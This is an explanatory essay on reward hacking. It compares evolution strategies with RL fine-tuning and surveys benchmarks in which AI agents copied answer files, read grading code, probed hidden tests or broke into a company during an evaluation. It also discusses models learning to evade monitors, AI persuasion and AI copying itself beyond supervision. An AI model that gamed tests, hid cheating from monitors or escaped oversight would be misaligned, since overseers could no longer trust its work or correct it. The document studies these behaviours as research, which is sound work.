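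A classifier with 1,000 categories was harder to fool, and success depended heavily on how the program represented a picture. When each pixel could change independently, the classifier's median confidence was only about 22 per cent after 20,000 generations. With a representation that favours regular shapes and repeated patterns, it was about 88 per cent after 5,000. Gradient ascent, which uses the classifier's internal workings to choose changes to the picture, also found unrecognizable images that received very high confidence. The experiment did not test which search method was stronger, and the effect of the representation was so large that someone comparing methods carelessly could easily mistake it for a difference in search strength.

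The result is now mostly of historical interest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that the larger classifier became much harder to fool after they retrained it with fooling images as an extra category, though retraining did not help the digit classifier. A year later, Nguyen and other colleagues restricted gradient ascent to images that a generative network could make, and the search produced recognizable objects. Later researchers trained classifiers on deliberately altered images, and gradient ascent on those classifiers often produces recognizable pictures. Whether a search produces nonsense thus depends on the evaluator's training and the range of available images, as well as on the search method.

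Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported in 2018 that a very simple evolution strategy could learn to play Atari games. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and is meant to advance to the next level after changing the colour of every cube. One evolved player finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance, the platforms began to blink, and the player collected close to a million points. The trick failed in most test runs, even with the same player.

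The evolution strategy found the bug without being given any information about it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by making its actions more likely when they lead to reward, may not have missed such tricks, as people sometimes say it did. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning system that DeepMind published in 2020, scored more than 500,000 points on Q\*bert, whereas the human tester in the standard benchmark scored about 13,000. A score that high suggests that Agent57 had found something other than ordinary play, although the score alone cannot confirm it.

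### Evolution strategies for language models

The most relevant comparison uses language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used two methods, with the same rewards, to *fine-tune* models, which means training already trained models further on a particular task.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. Training then adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Qiu and colleagues used two standard versions, PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.

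An evolution strategy changes the model before it answers. Each round has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random amount to every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) of each copy.
2. Have every copy answer the training questions, and record its reward.
3. Standardize the rewards, so that the average copy scores 0, better ones score above 0 and worse ones below.
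4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its standardized reward, average the results, and move the original model a small distance in that direction.

In symbols, if θ is the list of parameters, ε the random changes, Z the standardized rewards, N the number of copies and α the step size, the new parameters are

θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Here is one round for a single parameter and four copies, with invented numbers:

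| Random change | Reward | Standardized reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.7 | +1.26 | +1.01 |
| +0.3 | 0.6 | +0.63 | +0.19 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.63 | +0.25 |
| −1.1 | 0.3 | −1.26 | +1.39 |

The products average 0.71, so the parameter increases. The worst-performing copy accounts for almost half of the total because its failure is a reason to move the parameter in the opposite direction.

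Despite its name, then, this method is not a copy of natural selection. A moth that the jays eat leaves no descendants and has no say in which direction the next generation varies. In the evolution strategy no copy leaves descendants, successful or not. The program discards all 30 and uses their scores to estimate a direction of improvement for a single model. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an evolution strategy with enough copies came close to the performance of ordinary gradient descent. It also starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, while an orchid's ancestors had to begin with whatever scents they happened to make. (Researchers also combine the two fields the other way round, by having language models propose variants in an evolutionary search.)

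### Is the evolution strategy a weak searcher?

A method that is bad at raising scores would be expected to find few exploits, so the evolution strategy's strength as an optimizer matters here. Qiu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the Countdown task, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Both methods used the same total number of training samples, and the evolution strategy did better on all seven models. In most cases it needed less than 20 per cent as many samples as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

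The evolution strategy was therefore the stronger optimizer by this report's definition. Two later studies cast doubt on the size of its lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution strategy on two of the same models but used a different implementation of GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems each model solved, with the best reinforcement-learning result in each case.

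| Study and model | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Abdi and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6 | 15.2 |
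| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 78.6 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, the two groups got almost the same result from the evolution strategy, but Abdi and colleagues got a much better result from reinforcement learning. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, their reinforcement-learning score was nearly four times that of Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues had tried to be fair by testing four combinations of settings for each model and keeping the best. Still, much of the evolution strategy's original lead probably came from reinforcement-learning runs that performed below their potential.

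Other tasks show no clear winner. On three further sets of mathematics problems, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO slightly ahead in five of six comparisons. Hoy and colleagues found the evolution strategy ahead on mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, provided it ran for 300 rounds. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained by evolution strategies can solve more problems when they have several attempts at each, which may be another advantage. Overall, the two methods seem about equally strong, so weakness alone does not explain why the evolution strategy avoids exploits.

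### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues next trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers, using a reward that takes no account of whether an answer is correct. If y is the model's answer and s is the shortest correct one, the reward is

R = −|length of y − length of s|

There were only two training questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", whose shortest correct answer is "8". The reply "The answer is 8" is correct but 14 characters too long, so it scores −14. The reply "8" scores 0, as does any other single character, such as "#". An exploit can therefore tie with the best honest answer but not beat it.

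GRPO sometimes hacked this reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak or absent. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and never hacked the reward. Its average rewards on eight test questions were similar to or slightly higher than GRPO's, so poor optimization does not explain the absence of hacking.

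This is a counterexample to the idea that any two searches that raise a flawed score equally far will find the same exploits, but it rests on few runs. Qiu and colleagues trained four models at each setting and report that GRPO hacked the reward "sometimes", without giving a count. They tested the evolution strategy at three levels of random noise, for a total of 12 runs. If the runs were independent, finding no hacking in 12 would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as 22 per cent.

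The experiment also tests only the situation in which "8" and "#" earn the same reward. Maximizing the reward does not favor either one, so each method's starting point and way of exploring determine which it reaches. In many of the cases that worry AI developers, an exploit scores *higher* than honest work, and the experiment does not show what an evolution strategy would do then. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues trained on tasks with checkable answers, where there is less to exploit, so their results do not show this either.

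### Why a narrow exploit may not attract the search

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies resist reward hacking because they improve the average reward of a neighbourhood of solutions. In each round, they test copies of the current model with altered parameters. If a hack works only at very precise parameter values, these copies will fail to reproduce it, so it will add little to the average.

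The mathematics behind this is sound. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the quantity that the method maximizes as

f_σ(θ) = average of f(θ + σε)

where f is the original reward, σ is the size of the random changes and ε follows a normal distribution. This averaging smooths out sudden jumps in the reward, even when an answer can only be right or wrong.

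Suppose there is only one parameter. An honest solution gives a reward of 1 over a very broad range, so a search centred there gets an average reward of about 1. Elsewhere, an exploit gives a reward of 10, but only in a range one tenth as wide as σ, with zero reward on either side. When the search is centred on the exploit, about 4 per cent of copies land in that range, so the average reward is 0.4. The search does better with the honest solution, even though the exploit's reward is ten times as large.

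The result changes quickly as the exploit gets wider:

| Width of the exploit, as a multiple of σ | Copies that land in it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 38% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 68% | 6.8 |

With smoothing, an exploit about a quarter as wide as σ scores the same as the honest solution, and wider ones score much higher. Smoothing therefore protects only against narrow exploits. Flattering users might be a broad exploit, since a model that does it would probably keep doing it after small changes to its parameters.

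The position of the exploit matters too. If the narrow exploit lies inside the honest range, the 96 per cent of copies that miss it still earn 1 each. The average at its centre is then

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36

which is more than the 1 available elsewhere in the honest range. The search will move towards the exploit, and the final model, which has no random changes added, will sit on top of it and earn 10. Real models have billions of parameters, which can make an exploit much harder to hit. One that is equally narrow in two directions catches only 0.16 per cent of copies. But nobody knows how many directions matter for a typical exploit, so the one-dimensional example shows how the protection could work and not how strong it is.

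Qiu and colleagues also offer a different explanation. GRPO picks each word or symbol partly at random, so over many answers it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns a high reward. In the evolution strategy, all the randomness is in the parameters, and each copy of the model always gives its most likely answer. A model that would almost never choose "#" may never try it. On this account, the evolution strategy avoided the exploit because it did not encounter it, and smoothing contributed little.

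The conciseness experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for smoothing yet. One test would be to reduce σ and keep everything else the same. If smoothing provides the protection, narrow exploits should start to appear. Another test would be to let the copies choose their words at random, as GRPO does, and see whether the meaningless symbols return.

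Measurements of how far the models move give smoothing only indirect support. Hoy and colleagues found that accuracy changes gradually along the path from the original model to the one trained by the evolution strategy. Along GRPO's path it rises very quickly and falls soon after passing the trained model. This fits the idea that evolution strategies settle in broad regions. But the parameters had also moved about 90 to 100 times as far under the evolution strategy, and most of that movement seems to have been aimless. If the changes were a pure random walk, the distance moved after T rounds in a model with d parameters would be

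α · √(d · T / N)

For Hoy and colleagues' model of about 4 billion parameters, with α = 0.00075, 100 rounds and 30 copies, this gives 86.6, close to the 87.3 they measured. Accuracy may therefore change slowly along the path simply because most of the path is unrelated to the task.

This drift is a drawback for using evolution strategies as a safer way to train, because models that hack one reward less often may still lose more of the abilities that the reward does not measure. Qiu and colleagues had found that models trained with evolution strategies stayed closer to the original model's behaviour than models trained with GRPO. But in experiments by Hoy and colleagues, training on mathematics changed the answers to chemistry questions far more under the evolution strategy than under GRPO. After four tasks, the model trained with the evolution strategy had lost 3.7 points on a test of general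 knowledge, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. Abdi and colleagues saw a fall of roughly 10 per cent on a test of earlier abilities, which continued after the model had stopped improving at Countdown.

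## Observations of AI systems

If the argument is right, AI models that do better work should also exploit their evaluators more often when they face the same tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theoretical framework in which reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, because stronger optimization pushes a model towards outputs that its evaluator misjudges. Since 2025, several groups have given many models the same tasks and counted the exploits. The rate rises with capability in some of these comparisons and falls in others. The comparisons mostly record how often a model exploits its evaluator, not how many attempts it needs to find the exploit, so they provide much less evidence on whether more capable models find exploits sooner.

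### Tasks with and without an honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. On the tasks it adapted from a collection of real software problems, more capable models generally cheated more. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best performer, cheated 54.0 per cent of the time on one version of these tasks. Newer Claude models from Anthropic were an exception, cheating less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

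*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. It compares a program's score on visible tests, which the agent can use, with its score on hidden tests, and treats the gap as a measure of hacking. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. The paper measured strength coarsely, using a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. An honest but badly written program can also fail hidden tests, so part of the trend may just be that stronger models write better code.

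The two results are compatible if capability has two effects. A stronger model is better at finding exploits, but it also needs them less because it can solve more tasks honestly. Suppose a model solves a share h of its tasks honestly and cheats on a share e of the rest. Its exploit rate is then

(1 − h) · e

The table uses invented numbers, with e = 0.2 for the weaker model and e = 0.5 for the stronger one.

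| Tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
| Harder | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| Impossible | 1 × 0.2 = 20% | 1 × 0.5 = 50% |

The stronger model cheats much more readily when it is stuck, yet it looks more honest on ordinary tasks. A falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less inclined to cheat.

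In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and left the tests where the agents could read or edit them. The hacking rate showed no overall trend over time but fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that hacking had only moved to harder tasks than theirs. Nine of the problems had faulty or overly narrow tests, some of which were almost impossible to pass honestly. OpenAI's coding agent Codex copied expected answers into its program in four of those nine problems, but in only one of the other 145.

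Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reports that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain existing answers to hard problems instead of working them out, but that such attempts were rare on easy problems. The models kept looking even though no answers were available. Gui concludes that this is a shortcut they learned in training and not a sign of intelligence. The lack of available answers is not enough to establish this, because an agent cannot know that there is nothing to find until it has looked.

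### Thirteen models on one benchmark

Need does not fully explain why AI systems exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data-processing and programming tasks that had both honest solutions and shortcuts. A program searched the logs of each run for signs of an exploit, such as an agent reading a file meant for the grader. Thaman checked 50 of the runs it flagged and agreed with 47, and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. A separate grader recomputed the answers on hidden data to decide whether the agent had succeeded. The table lists eight of the models in order of success, with all figures in per cent.

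| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

The share of tasks a model solves is a poor predictor of its exploit rate. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two is about 0.26, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts.

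The harder versions required more honest work and left the shortcuts unchanged. Every model's exploit rate rose, as we would expect if models cheat out of need. But o3 also cheated when it was not stuck. One log-search task took about eight steps to solve honestly, but in one run o3 noticed a file that contained the answers and copied them in two.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data for small prediction tasks. In one task, the training data and the public test came from the same sources, so an agent could look up a source's earlier results instead of learning the underlying pattern. The lookup failed on a hidden test with new sources. Language models judged whether each agent had hacked the task, and the rates ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Kimi recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs,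 and its rate in the rest was 46.8 per cent. An agent that does little work has few opportunities to cheat, so a weak agent can look honest.

Some of this behaviour is arguably not hacking. Looking up a source's earlier results is sensible if later data will come from the same source, and half the runs included no warning against it. But agents hacked in 54.0 per cent of the runs with a warning.

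A model's hacking rate also varies a great deal between benchmarks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two models that best combined a low hacking rate with a high rate of honest wins, but it hacked 69.4 per cent of its runs in Prasad and colleagues' tests. A plot of hacking against capability on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would behave elsewhere.

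### When cheating decides the score

Exploits can also make capability hard to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

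METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first. METR considers none of the estimates robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change METR's conclusions.

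This report defines a stronger optimizer by the scores it reaches, so Sol's cheating makes it stronger. The claim that stronger optimizers exploit their evaluators more would then be partly true by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to measure ability separately, for example with hidden tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that when METR counted cheating as failure, Sol performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and worse than Claude Mythos. So the model that METR caught cheating most often was probably not the most capable at honest work.

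### Other differences between the models

Models that differ in capability usually differ in training too. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training consisted of reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9 per cent of tasks. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, exploited 0.6 per cent. R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks, so its extra capability is unlikely to explain a rate more than 20 times as high. The two training processes also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that training can affect the rate of exploitation much more than capability does.

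Training can also lower the rate of hacking. The rate fell among Claude models, as would be expected if Anthropic had trained them against hacking, but the benchmarks cannot show that such training was the cause.

The earlier distinction between aiming for a high evaluation and aiming for good work implies that a model's disposition also matters. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR asked o3 whether an exploit it had planned followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" all 10 times. People who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. People also rarely used the simpler ways to cheat available to them, such as starting the clock late. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security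 evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

How often an agent hacks also depends on what it can see and do. METR detected hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one set of software tasks and in roughly 30 per cent on a set of AI research tasks, more than 43 times as often. On the research tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have made the program easier to bypass and even given o3 the idea. The research tasks may also have been harder. METR used different software to run them too, but this may matter little, since Prasad and colleagues found no significant change when they ran two models in different software.

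Better detection can make later models look worse, and poor detection can make any model look better. METR compared two ways of finding hacks in the same set of runs by an earlier Claude model. One was to inspect unusually high scores, and the other was to have a second model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two hacks, inspecting high scores found one more, and reading transcripts found another two. If the methods miss hacks independently of each other, a standard estimate of the total is

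3 × 4 / 2 = 6

where 3 and 4 are the numbers each method found and 2 is the overlap. On this estimate, inspecting high scores alone found only half the hacks. The numbers are tiny, and a well-hidden hack could escape both methods, so the true total could be higher.

A fall in detected misconduct may also mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed far less misconduct.

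### Language models inside an evolutionary search

Some systems combine planning and selection. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. Unlike the evolution strategies used for fine-tuning, AlphaEvolve changes programs rather than the language model.

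Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, including Terence Tao, reported in 2025 that it was good at finding loopholes in the programs that checked its answers. For example, it exploited checks that were too forgiving of approximate solutions. The same year, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced very large speed gains from a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. After outside programmers questioned the results, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

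Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, describes three risks. If the score adds up several sub-scores, the search may raise the easiest one and neglect the rest. If breaking a rule only reduces the score, the search may produce solutions that break the rule and still score well despite the penalty. It may also find inputs that make the evaluator return an inflated score, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data.

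The penalty problem can arise even when the evaluator has no bugs. Suppose a valid program scores 80 and one that ignores a memory limit scores 100. With a penalty of 10 points, the invalid program still wins, 90 to 80. The user needs a penalty of more than 20 points, or a rule that rejects invalid programs regardless of their score.

Google Cloud's guide recommends testing the winning programs on fresh data, running each program twice on the same input, and checking for programs that finish in microseconds, which probably already contain the answers. These checks can catch an exploit whether the language model planned it or produced it by accident. The guide also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see. Hiding the code makes exploits harder to plan but does not prevent accidental ones, which selection keeps if they score well.

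Foresight should help most with exploits that need several changes at once, as in the example of the overwritten answer file. A language model has also learned many tricks from the code in its training data, so it rarely has to start with random changes. However, the reported loopholes do not show how much foresight or learned tricks contributed. A model may have planned an exploit after reading the evaluator, reproduced a similar trick from its training data, or made an ordinary mistake that happened to score well.

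An experiment could compare three searches against the same evaluator, each with the same number of trials: one that makes random changes, one that uses a language model that cannot see the scoring code, and one that uses a language model that can. The difference between the last two would show how much seeing the scoring code helps. The difference between the first two would be harder to interpret, because the model has both remembered tricks and an ability to predict what will work.

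### Persuading people

People also evaluate the work of AI systems, and a persuasive system might get their approval without deserving it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

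The researchers gave the humans substantial help. The best debaters could win bonuses of up to £1,000, chose the proposals, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group and the AI's lead over each group, both in points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
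| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight more hours to practise with the AI and study what it would have said in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. But its lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to about the debaters' length and speed. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from volume than from choosing better arguments, much as a cuckoo chick gets more food by calling faster.

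The AI could also persuade people to give away money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

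A persuasive message is an exploit only if it wins agreement that its content does not justify. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence is using their judgement properly, and most policy proposals have no agreed correct rating that would show whether the change was a mistake.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups and AI conditions, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75 per cent. Participants were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. An AI that invented plausible facts might therefore persuade people about as well as one that looked them up.

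But the AI did not have to invent facts to win. The researchers had told it to rely on information, a strategy that had worked well in earlier tests, and some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A better test of exploitation would keep the number of claims the same, vary how many are false, and use questions with known answers. The participants also differed from people who check an AI system's work, who may have more time, relevant expertise and the means to verify what it says.

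### Repairing the evaluator

When developers discover an exploit, they can repair the evaluator, retrain the model, or both. Thaman tested several repairs, including stricter checks on the output, protected scoring files and fewer files for the agent to read. Together, the repairs reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of tasks solved hardly changed. The most effective single repair reduced the rate by only 41.5 per cent, so agents evidently had several ways to cheat. The remaining 0.8 per cent includes only exploits that Thaman's program could recognise.

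METR warns that retraining a model by penalising it whenever a monitor model catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Hosts that reject foreign eggs similarly favour parasites with better mimicry. METR cites experiments in which models that were strongly penalised in this way learned to evade the monitor. It suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, which removes the reward for the exploit without teaching the model to hide it. This works best when the flaw is in a program, because developers can't patch human raters in the same way, though they can give them more time and better tools.

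Telling a model not to cheat takes less work than either method but is less reliable. The warning that Prasad and colleagues added reduced hacking by 6.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI will not evolve as wild animals do, because developers control its training. AI development does meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, since systems vary, some variants spread more than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, and it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which ones to copy,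 modify or abandon and can therefore select for the traits they want.

Boudry and Friederich do not claim that a domesticated system is safe, since breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose and an army could do the same with AI. They also address the objection that an AI system might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. They reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks's argument was supposed to explain. A gradual increase in selfishness would have to continue over many generations of systems without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

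This answers the claim about selfishness well, but it is less reassuring about exploits. A breeder can select only for what he can detect, and selection for high test scores can favour exploits in a model that is neither selfish nor deceitful. R1-Zero's exploit rate suggests that training that developers fully control can leave a model much more inclined to exploit its evaluators. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that systems will die out quickly if they fail to do what people want, but that depends on people noticing the failure.

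Developers have an advantage over a cuckoo's host because they can examine a single failure and change the evaluator before the next training run. They would lose this advantage if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich compare to domestic animals going feral. The systems best at obtaining computing power and making copies would then spread, and repairing a test suite would not stop them.
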